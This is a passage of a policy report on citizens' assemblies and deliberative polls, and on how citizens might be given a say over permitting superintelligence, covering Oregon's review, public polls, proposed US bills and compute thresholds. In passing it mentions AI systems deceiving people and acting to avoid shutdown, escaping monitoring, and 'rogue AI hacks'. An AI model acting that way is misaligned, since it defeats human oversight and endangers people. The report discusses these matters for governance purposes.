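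Simon and Vrydagh interviewed 14 people, including eight members of parliament, about the first five committees. The interviewees thought the model worked overall and valued the contact between citizens and politicians, but none of those listed was a citizen participant. The researchers themselves observed that some legislators dominated the discussions, because they knew the subject and were used to debating, and then voted along party lines. Simon and Vrydagh therefore doubt how far the recommendations were the citizens' own.

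They also describe two cases of interference with the agenda. Residents had proposed topics on homelessness and biodiversity by petition. Parliament rewrote both without consulting the petitioners, who then disowned the committees. When citizens on the biodiversity committee wanted to protect the Friche Josaphat, a stretch of wild land in the city, Socialist members of parliament pressed the head of the facilitation team to tell participants that the site was off limits. The facilitators refused, but if they had agreed, the two-vote system would not have exposed the pressure.

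### Oregon: a panel that advises voters

Residents of the US state of Oregon can put a proposed law, called an initiative, to a public vote by collecting enough signatures. In the Citizens' Initiative Review, a small panel studies an initiative, and voters receive the panel's findings. The state tried this with two measures in 2010. Ballotpedia's *Oregon Citizens' Initiative Review Commission* records that the legislature made the review permanent in 2011, by 36 votes to 22 in the House and 22 to 8 in the Senate.

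The Oregon Legislature's *Chapter 250*, the state's law on initiatives, sets out the procedure. A commission selects one or more initiatives, giving weight to their cost and to whether they would change the state constitution. For each, it convenes a panel of 18 to 24 voters who reflect the electorate in residence, party, voting history and age. The panel meets for three to five days, with equal time for supporters and opponents unless most panellists decide otherwise.

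The panel can then write statements of up to 250 words each, including one for the measure, one against it and one listing its key findings. Advocates from both sides may comment on the drafts, but the panel decides the wording. The state prints the statements in the pamphlet it mails to every registered voter. Former panellists hold six of the 11 seats on the commission that runs the process.

The review has better experimental evidence behind it than any other scheme in this comparison. *Deliberative panels as a source of public knowledge* (Gastil, Ársælsson and colleagues, 2023) combined survey experiments on 13 reviews in Oregon and four other states between 2010 and 2018. In the month before each election, researchers randomly varied what voters read and asked them whether factual claims about the measure were true. The data cover 10,872 voters and 82 claims.

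Without the citizens' statement, 44 per cent of people picked the correct answer. Gastil and colleagues report that about 60 per cent of those who read it did so, but they also describe the gain as about 10 points, which would make the figure 54 per cent. The average effect was 0.18 standard deviations, which is small by the usual conventions. Voters learned something about 12 of the 13 measures. Readers of the official voter guide got 44 per cent of answers correct, compared with 50 per cent for readers of the citizens' statement.

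The effect was about the same for Democrats and Republicans, which is encouraging, since people often reject facts that don't suit their party. It was larger among people who already believed that ordinary citizens could solve problems by talking. On three of the 69 claims with enough data, readers did significantly worse than non-readers, but these differences were no longer significant once the researchers corrected for the number of tests.

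These experiments measured knowledge, and a voter can know more facts without judging a measure any better. They also gave participants the statement, whereas only a little over 40 per cent of Oregon voters seek it out in the pamphlet. *Assessing the Electoral Impact of the 2010 Oregon Citizens' Initiative Review* found that reading one early statement changed how people intended to vote. So two dozen citizens with no formal power can affect an election, at least through the voters who read their statement.

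Oregon's official reviews lapsed because the commission that runs them lacked money. The legislature established the commission but gave it no public funds. To protect the panels from influence, the law also bans contributions from political committees and from company and union treasuries, which left foundations and individual donors. The commission must check its account four months before each general election and may not hold reviews if the balance is too low. It held no statewide review in 2018 or 2020 for lack of funds, according to the Oregon Legislative Policy and Research Office's *Direct Democracy in Oregon* (2020).

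Supporters tried to fix this with Oregon's *Senate Bill 755* (2019), which would have created an endowment. Gastil wrote *Thoughts on the CIR From Afar* in support of the review while the bill was under discussion. In November 2020 the commission still depended entirely on donations. A briefing in the Oregon Legislature's files attributes some of the opposition to wealthy interest groups that write ballot measures, on the grounds that the statements weaken their advertising. The briefing's author was working with Healthy Democracy, the organisation that designed the review, so this is one side's account.

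A 2023 bill in the Oregon Legislature would have abolished the commission, but the commission remains in statute. It had nothing to review in November 2026 because, for the first time since 1966, no initiative qualified for the ballot, according to News From The States' *Are we letting Oregon's initiative process become a playground for political weirdness?* (2026).

Oregon shows that a government can also avoid a citizens' body by keeping the law and withholding the money. Ostbelgien's budget creates a similar risk, but Oregon's law goes further by forbidding the reviews when funds run out. If a government needed citizens' consent before it could act, it would have to remain barred from acting even when the citizens' body had no money. Otherwise the legislature could end the requirement by not funding the body.

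### The case against letting citizens decide

A group that makes a binding decision needs a stronger justification than one that gives advice, because people who had no part in the decision have to live with it. The philosopher Cristina Lafont makes the best-known argument against binding power in *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2019). A lottery produces a group that thinks roughly as the public does. The members then study and argue, and some change their minds, as intended, so by the time they vote they no longer think as the public does. People outside the group have not gone through the same discussion and can't tell whether it would have convinced them. If the vote binds them, they must obey on trust, which Lafont calls blind deference.

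The gap between participants' views and the public's can be large. In Mongolia's first poll, support for a second chamber fell from 61 to 30 per cent over a weekend. If that result had been binding, a few hundred people would have overruled what was probably a majority of the public because of a discussion the public had not taken part in. Even someone who trusted the sampling could not know which side they would have taken after the discussion, since 30 per cent of participants still wanted the chamber.

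Fishkin answers that the opinions participants abandon were often not worth much. Most people have little reason to study a policy closely, so what they tell a pollster may reflect a slogan or a headline. He therefore treats the sample's final view as the better guide. Lafont can accept this and still object that participants who found good arguments can publish them and try to persuade everyone else. She supports using such groups to challenge laws, or to warn the public that official policy has diverged from its views, as long as the public can still disagree.

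A second objection concerns accountability. Voters also defer to members of parliament, but they can read a party's programme before an election and vote its members out at the next one. They cannot vote out the members of a citizens' assembly, who go home when their work is done. Pilet, Bol and colleagues (2023), in *Public support for deliberative citizens’ assemblies selected through sortition*, cite Lafont's point that assembly members, by design, do not answer to the rest of society as elected politicians do.

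The political theorist Hélène Landemore, who defends lottery-based government in *Open Democracy* (2020), replies that elections give voters only weak control. Voters choose between whole programmes every few years and rarely know how their representative voted on a given bill. Safeguards such as short terms, published reasons, conflict-of-interest rules and a right for the wider public to demand a referendum can replace the threat of losing office.

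Her reply is stronger when a decision is hard to reverse. If a government permitted superintelligence and the result was a disaster, voting that government out would come too late to help. Fear of losing the next election might make politicians more careful beforehand, but it might also make them hurry if voters wanted quick economic gains.

The third objection is that power attracts people who want to use it. Companies have little reason to spend money influencing advice that a government can ignore, but they would have good reason to influence a binding vote on a valuable technology. Swaying a few people could be enough. In South Korea, 471 people voted, and 59.5 per cent chose to resume construction. If 45 of those who voted to resume had switched sides, the majority would have voted to halt it.

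Supporters of sortition can answer the simplest version of this worry fairly well. Nobody knows who the members will be until the draw, so lobbyists can't cultivate them for years beforehand. Members also don't have to finance campaigns or seek re-election. Organisers can withhold members' names until after the vote, though they can't easily stop people from approaching members online.

But lobbyists can bypass the members and approach the moderators, the experts, the staff who write the briefing or the officials who choose the question. These people are all known in advance, and some of them do the job repeatedly. In Brussels, politicians who wanted to keep a site off the agenda went to the head of the facilitators. Oregon protected its panels by banning money from companies and campaigns, but did not replace it with public funds. A body with binding power would need both the ban and public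 funding.

### The case for letting them decide

Landemore's main argument is that lotteries are more equal than elections. Elections favour people who are confident, well connected and able to raise money, so in practice most citizens have no chance of holding power, whereas a lottery gives everyone the same chance. Her second argument, developed in *Democratic Reason* (2013), is about the quality of decisions. A group with varied backgrounds and ways of thinking is more likely to notice what each member has missed than a group of able people who resemble one another, and a random draw is an easy way to get that variety.

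The equality is incomplete because it covers only the invitation, as in the Belgian draw. The chance is also tiny, at one in 100,000 for a panel of 500 in a country with 50 million adults. A critic could say that a referendum treats people more equally, since everyone takes part.

Defenders can reply that one vote among 50 million also gives a person almost no influence, and no reason to spend a month studying the question. Fishkin makes this a central point in *When the People Speak* (2009). He wants three things from a democratic process: political equality, mass participation and real deliberation. He argues that pursuing any two tends to undermine the third. A referendum provides equality and participation, but most voters do not deliberate much. A random sample provides equality and deliberation but leaves nearly everyone out.

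Fishkin's work suggests some caution about binding power. The Mongolian law he advised on leaves the final decision to parliament or the voters. He and the law professor Bruce Ackerman proposed a national holiday on which the whole electorate would deliberate before a presidential election. His argument that considered judgment should count for more does not by itself show that a sample of citizens should make the final decision.

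A power to block is easier to defend than a power to legislate. If a government needed the consent of both parliament and a random sample of citizens to lift a prohibition, the sample could not impose anything new on the public, and elected politicians would still be accountable for going ahead. This removes much of Lafont's objection in cases where the sample consents.

Giving the sample only a veto weakens the objection that it binds people who took no part in its discussion, but less so when the sample says no. People who might have gained from a new medicine or a cheaper service would then lose it. A defender of the veto would have to show that mistaken permission is much worse than mistaken delay. That is plausible for a technology whose effects may be irreversible, but it does not hold for most of the subjects these bodies have dealt with, such as housing or school phones.

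Oregon's design suggests how to meet Lafont's objection by leaving the final decision to voters. A panel of citizens studies the question, the public reads the panel's reasons, and then everyone votes. Nobody defers blindly, because each voter can reject the panel's findings. The drawback is that most voters have not studied the matter, and advertising can still sway them.

### What the public wants

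The worry about deference would matter somewhat less in practice if people would accept a binding decision by a randomly selected group. The largest relevant survey, by Pilet and colleagues, is not very encouraging. They questioned people in 15 Western European countries in March and early April 2020 and analysed 14,043 responses. Respondents rated the idea of letting randomly selected citizens make decisions "instead of politicians" on a scale from 0 (very bad) to 10 (very good).

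The average was 4.32. (The article calls this figure a median, but people could choose only whole numbers.) About 18 per cent chose 0 and about 6 per cent chose 10. Answers were typically somewhat lower in Denmark and Norway, and higher in French-speaking Belgium. People in countries that had already held many assemblies were no more favourable than people elsewhere.

Pilet and colleagues asked about a group that makes decisions because they expected even people who disliked assemblies to approve of an advisory one, which would seem harmless. They note that earlier studies found more support for advisory bodies. This is consistent with polls in Luxembourg, cited by El Herfi and colleagues, in which most people wanted citizens' assemblies to be used more often.

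The wording also limits what we can infer from the result about authorization. It suggested a general replacement for parliament, and the survey did not ask about a citizens' veto over one exceptional decision. People who dislike the general replacement might accept such a veto, or they might think an exceptional decision is the last one to give to amateurs.

Support was strongest among people with less education, lower incomes and little confidence in their own political competence. A low opinion of political elites made the largest difference, up to 2.7 points on the scale. This is encouraging for advocates because it suggests that assemblies appeal to people whom ordinary politics has put off. But some of these supporters may have been rejecting politicians more than endorsing sortition.

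Pilet and colleagues also tested whether people like assemblies for their own sake or for the results they expect. They showed a random half of respondents how many people in their country shared their views on European integration, social benefits and immigration. Among respondents who saw the figures, support for assemblies on these issues was generally higher when most of the country agreed with the respondent.

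This matters because binding decisions need the consent of the people who lose. In South Korea, nearly all participants were ready to accept defeat, but they had spent a weekend listening to the other side. Most people affected by a binding vote would not have done so, and the survey suggests that some of their support would disappear once they expected to lose.

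## Proposals to give citizens' bodies a say over advanced AI

Many people who fear superintelligence want the public to agree before anyone builds it, but few have proposed a way for the public to agree or refuse. Most citizens' bodies that campaigners and scholars have suggested for AI would advise or set principles. Bills now before the US Congress would give approval powers to officials.

### A condition with no procedure

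The best-known demand for consent is the Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, released in October 2025. The signatories want a prohibition on developing superintelligence that lasts until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until it has "strong public buy-in". Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported the launch on 22 October. Soon afterwards thezvi, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, counted 32,214 signatures. (Thezvi is the pen name of the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who also signed.)

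The demand is one sentence long and leaves open how to measure buy-in, which public counts, how much support counts as strong, who decides whether the condition has been met, and whether the public may change its mind later. A series of opinion polls, a referendum, or a vote by a citizens' assembly might satisfy it, and these methods could easily give different results. In Mongolia's first deliberative poll, for instance, following the survey taken before the weekend would have meant approving a second chamber, while following the one taken after it would have meant rejecting one.

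At the launch, the institute relied on an opinion poll of 2,000 adults in the United States. Hardin quotes the institute's executive director, Anthony Aguirre, who complained that AI developers had never asked humanity whether superintelligence was acceptable. He added that the institute had asked, and that people thought it was not.

### What the poll measured

Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) gives the full results. The firm surveyed its sample online from 29 September to 5 October 2025. Respondents read a description of "superhuman AI", which closely matches the usual definition of superintelligence. The description mentioned that supporters expect enormous benefits and critics warn of extreme risks.

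Sixty-four per cent opposed developing such systems under current conditions. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* splits this into 30 per cent who wanted nobody ever to develop superhuman AI and 34 per cent who would allow it once somebody had confirmed that it could be controlled and made safe. Bryson Gillette classed another 16 per cent as ambiguous. A final 16 per cent were "bought in", meaning they accepted development through normal business processes or as quickly as possible.

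The campaign made the result sound more lopsided than it was. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said that 95 per cent of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. He based this on the 5 per cent who chose "as quickly as possible", according to the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025). His figure counts as opponents both people with no opinion and the roughly 11 per cent who were content with normal business processes. The press release also describes the 5 per cent as supporters of the status quo, although "normal business processes" arguably better describes how companies develop AI now. Adding the 5 and 11 per cent gives 16 per cent, a fairer but still low estimate of support for carrying on as before.

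If scientists ever declared superintelligence safe, the 34 per cent within the 64 per cent would have what they asked for, but the other 30 per cent would not. If everyone outside that 30 per cent were in favour, support would reach 70 per cent. Nobody has specified whether that would be strong enough.

Asked who should determine whether and how to develop advanced AI, respondents most often chose international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations. Technology companies came fourth. It is not clear that respondents wanted to make the decision themselves, since someone can want the public's agreement and still prefer that experts decide.

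Later polls by other firms found similar views, so the result probably doesn't depend on who published it. Hendrix (2026), in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*, compares five national surveys from 2026, in which between 55 and 77 per cent of adults thought that AI was moving too fast or should slow down. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, cites 63 per cent support for pausing AI development and data centre construction until safeguards are in place. But each survey used different wording, and people who think AI is moving too fast don't necessarily oppose superintelligence. Frazier (2026), in *Citizens’ Assemblies in AI Governance*, argues that polls indicate only broadly how people would judge particular proposals.

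### Objections to the condition

Most critics attacked the prohibition as a whole, but a reader commenting on thezvi's post objected to the two conditions. The reader asked whether any technology, from fire and the printing press to cars and mobile phones, had ever met them. All of these technologies caused a moral panic, the reader argued, so the demand for buy-in looked like an excuse to stop AI more or less forever.

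The history is overstated, because some people can panic even when there is wide acceptance among the rest. The worry about permanence is fairer, because without a threshold opponents can always argue that support is not yet strong enough, and supporters can claim that it is after one good poll.

Companies might also try to create the buy-in they need. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who signed the statement, remembers hearing at the company that it had to "sell the public on AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI at about human level) or people would not let it build the technology. A rule that depends on ordinary opinion polls would reward such campaigns.

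Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who helped write the US government's AI Action Plan, objects that the statement commits nobody to a workable law. In a debate with Tegmark, which The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence* reproduces, he made three main points:

- A statute would have to define superintelligence, and any definition would probably catch useful systems, such as one that had solved most of mathematics but posed no great danger.
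- Researchers can't find out whether such a system is safe without building at least large parts of it.
- If only one approved group may do that research, the ban creates a monopoly, perhaps a global one run by governments.

All three would also make it harder for the public to consent. People can't meaningfully agree to something the law hasn't defined. If a single approved project held all the evidence about safety, citizens would have to rely on the organisation asking for permission.

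Tegmark replied that the law need not define superintelligence. It could list the harms that society won't accept and require companies to show that their systems keep those harms small enough, as drug companies must do for medicines. Independent experts would then weigh the benefits against the harms and decide whether the system was good for the American people. This solves much of the drafting problem, but experts would be answering a question that, under the statement's second condition, is for the public to answer.

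Tegmark also defended the lack of detail, arguing that people rightly demanded a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". That is a reasonable defence of a petition, but a legislature that adopted the demand would still have to choose a procedure, and its choice could determine the outcome.

### What an assembly could do well

Xiyue (2026), in *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, approaches the problem by asking which tasks suit such a body. The essay separates four:

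1. **Stating values.** An assembly is well suited to deciding what a society wants from AI and how much risk it will accept. It has time to reflect, and no technical emergency to solve.
2. **Diagnosing an incident.** This should stay with specialists. It has to happen fast and takes expertise that members usually lack, and the details could be dangerous to share.
3. **Choosing an emergency response.** Officials must act quickly, but an assembly could set limits on their actions in advance.
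4. **Reviewing what institutions did.** Afterwards, an assembly can judge whether officials acted legitimately.

Xiyue's assembly would therefore set norms beforehand and judge conduct afterwards, but would not authorize anything in between. Its four tasks do not include deciding whether superintelligence may be built. That decision combines a technical finding about how likely a system is to escape control with a value judgement about whether that likelihood is acceptable. On Xiyue's reasoning, experts would make the finding and citizens would make the judgement. The Statement on Superintelligence divides its two conditions similarly.

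Two of Xiyue's reasons for keeping citizens away from technical work are somewhat weaker here, because a decision to grant permission can wait for months, and citizens who have heard an expert's estimate don't need to be able to produce it themselves. Sharing information is still dangerous. If the evidence included a system's ability to help design weapons, for example, members might see only a summary, and they would have to trust whoever wrote it.

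### Global assemblies and consultations

The most ambitious proposals come from Landemore, who defends government by lottery. *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (Landemore, Sorota and Tang, 2023) suggests a global assembly on AI, commissioned by the United Nations. Its members would agree on boundaries for the technology and write a universal bill of rights to guide its development. Local assemblies would then develop policies for their own countries, and former members of citizens' assemblies would help run the process. The global assembly would set norms, but developers would not need its permission to train a model.

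By the summer of 2026 Landemore thought that there might no longer be enough time to start with such an assembly. Landemore, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, proposes to begin with something faster and add slower stages if time allows:

1. Within months, AI companies would use their chatbots to ask people around the world what they want AI to do, what it should never do and who should govern it. AI models would turn the answers into a draft "constitution" for AI.
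2. People would then discuss the draft with one another online, with AI facilitators, and correct it.
3. Local and national citizens' assemblies, ideally combined with referendums, would send their results to a global assembly. It could ratify, amend or replace the earlier text.

The result would set norms but have no binding power. Landemore compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but which governments and campaigners have cited for decades. States and companies that refused to take part might lose access to joint safety research or preferential supplies of chips.

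The argument for starting with chatbots is that they reach many people. ChatGPT passed a billion monthly users in June 2026, and Meta reports a similar number for its own assistant. There is also some precedent, since in 2025 Anthropic used an AI interviewer to question nearly 81,000 of its users in 159 countries in one week.

Landemore admits that the participants might not represent humanity and that the models might distort what they said. She cites an *Economist* investigation that compared the apparent values of 25 leading models with surveys from 88 countries. The models were often more extreme than the average respondent, and in some cases more secular or individualist than any society in the data. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Supercooperation*, participants at a July 2026 workshop in Seoul raised a related concern about AI interviewers, which decide what to ask, what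 to remember and how to report it.

The sampling problem is worse if the question is whether to build superintelligence. In Bryson Gillette's survey, 27 per cent of people who opposed superhuman AI under current conditions had never used an AI tool. A consultation run through chatbots would miss most of those non-users. It would also put the companies that want to build the technology in charge of recording whether people object. Landemore does, however, want the United Nations to convene the final assembly so that the companies don't control the process.

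In September Landemore returned to the subject with Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026). The essay starts from the fact that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had all just agreed that AI development should slow down, but none of them could safely slow down alone. It compares this to a "stag hunt", a situation in game theory where everyone does best by cooperating but stops if they suspect that others will defect. In the original parable, hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, and one who leaves to chase a hare ruins the hunt for the rest.

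Hunters in this position need assurance that the others are staying put, not somebody to force them. Landemore and Tang therefore want independent checks on the companies and a witness that every side finds credible. Evaluators whom a company chooses to judge it against its own limits won't reassure its rivals or a foreign government. Landemore and Tang suggest that a citizens' assembly drawn from all of humanity, and independent of companies and governments, could slow the race. They reject the idea that only a global regulator with coercive powers could do this, and on their argument the assembly's influence would come mainly from trust.

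The stag hunt analogy holds only if every developer prefers a shared slowdown to winning. If a government would rather be first even when it knows its rivals have stopped, no witness would change its mind. Hendrix quotes President Trump's remark in September that "whoever wins AI, wins," which suggests that at least one government may think this way.

### Smaller roles: choosing a constitution, joining a UN process

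Tech Policy Press' *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* describes a council that would select three "constitutions", documents that set out how an AI system should behave. The candidates would include drafts by the leading AI companies. The council would have 100 members who represent the country and serve for two years, after a three-month briefing on AI.

Of all these bodies, the council comes closest to making a decision. But it would decide how AI systems behave, not whether companies may build them, and it could only choose among texts that others had written. Paris has shown how much a body can lose when someone else writes its list of options. Here, the companies would help write the options, and experts in government and industry would also compile the training materials.

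Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign whose supporters include the Global Citizens' Assembly and the Ada Lovelace Institute, wants community assemblies and global deliberation to become part of international AI governance. In July 2026 it published recommendations for the next Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a United Nations process. It asks for a place in government-led discussions, so its assemblies would be advisory.

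### Deliberations on AI so far

Several groups of citizens have already deliberated about AI, most of them with help from Fishkin's laboratory at Stanford. The table also lists two exercises on other subjects that people sometimes count as deliberations about AI.

| Date | Participants | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Reported July 2026 | 50 residents of a district in Seoul | Climate policy, with AI tools |
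| November 2025 | 503 people in India and the United States | Uses of AI agents |
| October 2025 | 202 people across the United States and 52 in Colorado | Colorado's law on decision-making algorithms |
| 2023 and 2024 | More than 1,000 people each time, in several countries | Meta's generative AI chatbots |
| 2022 | More than 6,300 people in 32 countries | Bullying in the metaverse |

The Korean assembly used AI but did not debate it. Euiyoung Kim, a professor at Seoul National University who sits on South Korea's presidential council on AI strategy, built an online platform that let other residents send their opinions to the 50 members. AI helped people clarify their submissions, sorted them by how common each view was, and summarised them for the assembly.

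Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* lists two guiding questions for the November 2025 poll: how people should use AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own), and where users see the most value in them. Meta organised the forum with Stanford and companies including Microsoft, Oracle and PayPal. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab planned another round for 2026 with more companies, and its page on the forum describes the exercise as a way to develop products that respond to public opinion. The exercise is useful as both market research and public consultation, but both questions presuppose that companies will build the agents, so a participant who would rather they didn't had no obvious way to say so.

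The poll on Colorado's law came closer to public policy. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* explains that participants considered rules for algorithms that help make decisions in areas such as employment, health care and housing. They also discussed who should be legally responsible for the results. The law does not deal with generative AI, let alone superintelligence.

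Its design was better than that of Mongolia's first poll, because the organisers compared the participants with control groups of 273 people nationally and 67 in Colorado. That helps separate the effect of deliberating from anything else that changed people's minds in those weeks. But only 52 people took part in Colorado, and even a perfectly random sample of that size has a margin of error of nearly 14 points either way.

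*Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports on Meta's first forum on generative AI. According to Landemore, Meta's two forums covered topics such as how open chatbots should be with users, cultural sensitivities and how long to keep people's data. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Artificial Intelligence Deliberative Experiments* also lists a poll in Taiwan about using AI to improve the integrity of information. The metaverse poll asked about behaviour in virtual reality, not AI, but it shows that the method can work online across dozens of countries. Stanford CDDRL's *Science and Technology* describes it as the first global deliberative poll.

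None of these exercises covered whether anyone should build superintelligence, so they provide no figures on how support for building it changes when people study the question together.

The nearest substitute for evidence from an actual assembly is Bryson Gillette's survey. Among respondents who scored high on a test of what AI can already do, 79 per cent considered human extinction a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 48 per cent of low scorers. This might suggest that an assembly would become more cautious as it learned.

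That inference has two problems. First, the test marked as correct the answer that AI can deceive people and act to avoid being shut down, so a high score partly measures belief in the behaviour that worries people. Second, 46 per cent of respondents who rated their own knowledge as advanced or expert supported unrestricted development, an unusually high share. Test scores and self-rated knowledge are therefore associated with opposite views, so it is unclear what an informed assembly would be likely to decide.

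### Who would hold the power to approve

Members of the US Congress have made three major proposals on advanced AI, none of which is law, according to *The strongest AI bills yet*, a December 2026 article in the newsletter Transformer. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

| Proposal | Main control over developers |
|---|---|
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Approval before a company releases an advanced model |
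| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Evaluations and a power to block models, without binding federal safety standards |

The MONITOR Act comes closest to an authorization, because a model would stay off the market if the regulator did not respond. But the approval covers only release, so a company could apparently train a superintelligent system and use it internally before getting approval. This avoids Ball's complaint that researchers must build a system to test it, but it would not satisfy people who think the main danger begins once the system exists. The SAFE AI Act's limits on the growth of capabilities would apply at an earlier stage, though most of that bill's measures would take 18 months to start.

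None of the three proposals appears to give randomly selected citizens a part in the decision. The regulator would answer to elected politicians, as the regulators that license medicines and nuclear plants do in most countries. Supporters of the bills could fairly say that this is how a representative democracy normally provides public control. But the present administration has rejected calls for a slowdown, despite the majorities Hendrix reports. A regulator under the same administration might approve a system that most voters wanted to stop.

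The fullest published design for a prohibition also leaves citizens out of the decision. Scher and colleagues propose an international agreement that would ban any training run using more than 10²⁴ computing operations, about a quarter of the number used to train the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval and monitoring by the coalition of member states, and smaller runs would need neither.

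An Executive Council would govern the agreement and could change these limits. The United States and China would be its first members, and other powerful states might join later. Scher and colleagues cite the Statement on Superintelligence with both of its conditions and present their agreement as a way to implement such a prohibition. But they describe the halt as lasting until developers can build superintelligence safely, and that description does not include public buy-in.

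Keeping the number of decision-makers small lets the Council respond faster when better algorithms make smaller training runs dangerous, because fewer parties must consent to an amendment. A citizens' body with a veto over every amendment would slow this down, including amendments that made the limits stricter. This argument is much weaker for a decision to end the prohibition, because delay does little harm if the agreement's premise about the danger is correct.

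## What a law requiring citizens' authorization of superintelligence would have to settle

No country has a law that makes superintelligence depend on the consent of citizens chosen by lottery. Predictions of how one would work have to be based on existing schemes for matters such as constitutions, nursing, embryo research and reactors. Some are fairly safe, because a loophole that worked for embryo research would work for AI too. Predicting how companies and governments would behave with far more money and power at stake is closer to guesswork.

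### One request under three laws

Suppose a country has banned superintelligence. A company applies to train a system it expects to outperform people at essentially all cognitive tasks, and the government wants to allow it.

Under a law on Mongolia's model, the legislature may not lift the ban until a random sample of citizens has deliberated. The legislature calls the poll, appoints the council that runs it and approves the themes. Holding the poll fulfils its legal duty, so it can lift the ban immediately even if 60 per cent of the participants oppose the application. If 60 per cent support it, the legislature must debate the matter but may refuse to lift the ban. Citizens gain a short delay (Mongolia's two polls took 22 and 54 days to organise) and a published result that might embarrass the government.

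Under a law on Ostbelgien's model, a permanent council could convene an assembly of up to 50 people and choose the experts without waiting for the government. If the assembly recommended against authorizing superintelligence, a parliamentary committee would have to discuss the recommendation in public and give reasons if it disagreed. But the legislature could still grant the authorization before the committee had answered.

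Under the third kind of law, the ban ends only if the legislature and a random sample of citizens both approve the same written permission. If 60 per cent of the sample refuse, the application fails, however many legislators support it. This kind of law has no clear precedent. Mongolia's constitutional referendums are binding in this way, but the whole electorate votes in them.

| Situation | Required poll | Permanent council | Citizens' veto |
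|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens refuse, legislature wants to proceed | Legislature may proceed | Legislature may proceed if it gives reasons | Ban stays |
| Citizens agree, legislature does not | Legislature must debate, but may keep the ban | Legislature may keep the ban if it gives reasons | Ban stays |
| Nobody consults the citizens | Breaks the law, but a court may be unable to act | Council can convene an assembly itself, without stopping the permission | Ban stays |
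| Legislature repeals the rule first | Possible by ordinary majority | Possible by ordinary majority | Possible by ordinary majority, unless the constitution protects the rule |

Only the third law makes citizens' consent a condition of building anything, so its clauses are the ones to work out.

### The act that needs permission

A ban has to name an act that inspectors can recognise before it happens. "Building superintelligence" is not such an act, because a developer may discover what a system can do only after training it. Waiting until release would be too late if the danger begins once the system exists.

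Regulators have often instead used training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Developers can estimate it in advance, and the chips needed for training are expensive and hard to hide. The European Union's AI Act sets extra duties for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and a US framework used a threshold of 10²⁶, according to *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025).

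A threshold based on training compute can be a poor measure of a model's ability. In December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that set new records, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that a threshold of 10²⁶ would miss some strong models, as IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports. He added that relying on this figure alone had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, outside regulation. In September, Pho's *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026) had reported that the state's law did not apply to a hack involving OpenAI.

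*backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, called the disclosure bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring big computing clusters. Vladimir Nesov replied that Anthropic's statement covered only most of its released models, so the most powerful ones may have used more.

Anthropic has recommended a lower threshold of 10²⁵ operations since June. This would help for a while, but algorithms keep improving. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that they become about six times as efficient each year. At that rate, a developer could match a 10²⁶ model with about 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations after one year and under 3 × 10²⁴ after two. A low threshold would also cover too many models for anyone to deliberate seriously on each. Kumar and Manning forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10²⁵ by the end of 2028, and many of these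 would probably be far from superintelligent.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) suggests that a compute threshold is better used to flag models that deserve closer scrutiny. Under an authorization law, developers above a low threshold would have to notify a regulator, and outside evaluators would then decide which few projects had to go to the citizens.

The evaluators would need a better measure of capability than compute. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed shared limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before developers refine it. Kaplan (2026) responds in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss doesn't reflect the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, which teaches models to solve problems and write code. Radar Digital reports that three successive versions of Claude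 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of ability. A developer could therefore stay within a limit on pretraining loss while its models kept improving.

Anthropic would rather combine tests of a finished model's abilities, tests of whether it can escape monitoring, and measures of how much AI contributes to its own development. The third measure matters because a laboratory whose AI did most of the research might reach superintelligence without an unusually large training run. For the same reason, Scher and colleagues would restrict research into better algorithms as well as the training itself. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, notes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed principles for legislation that include a speed limit to prevent fully automated self-improvement.

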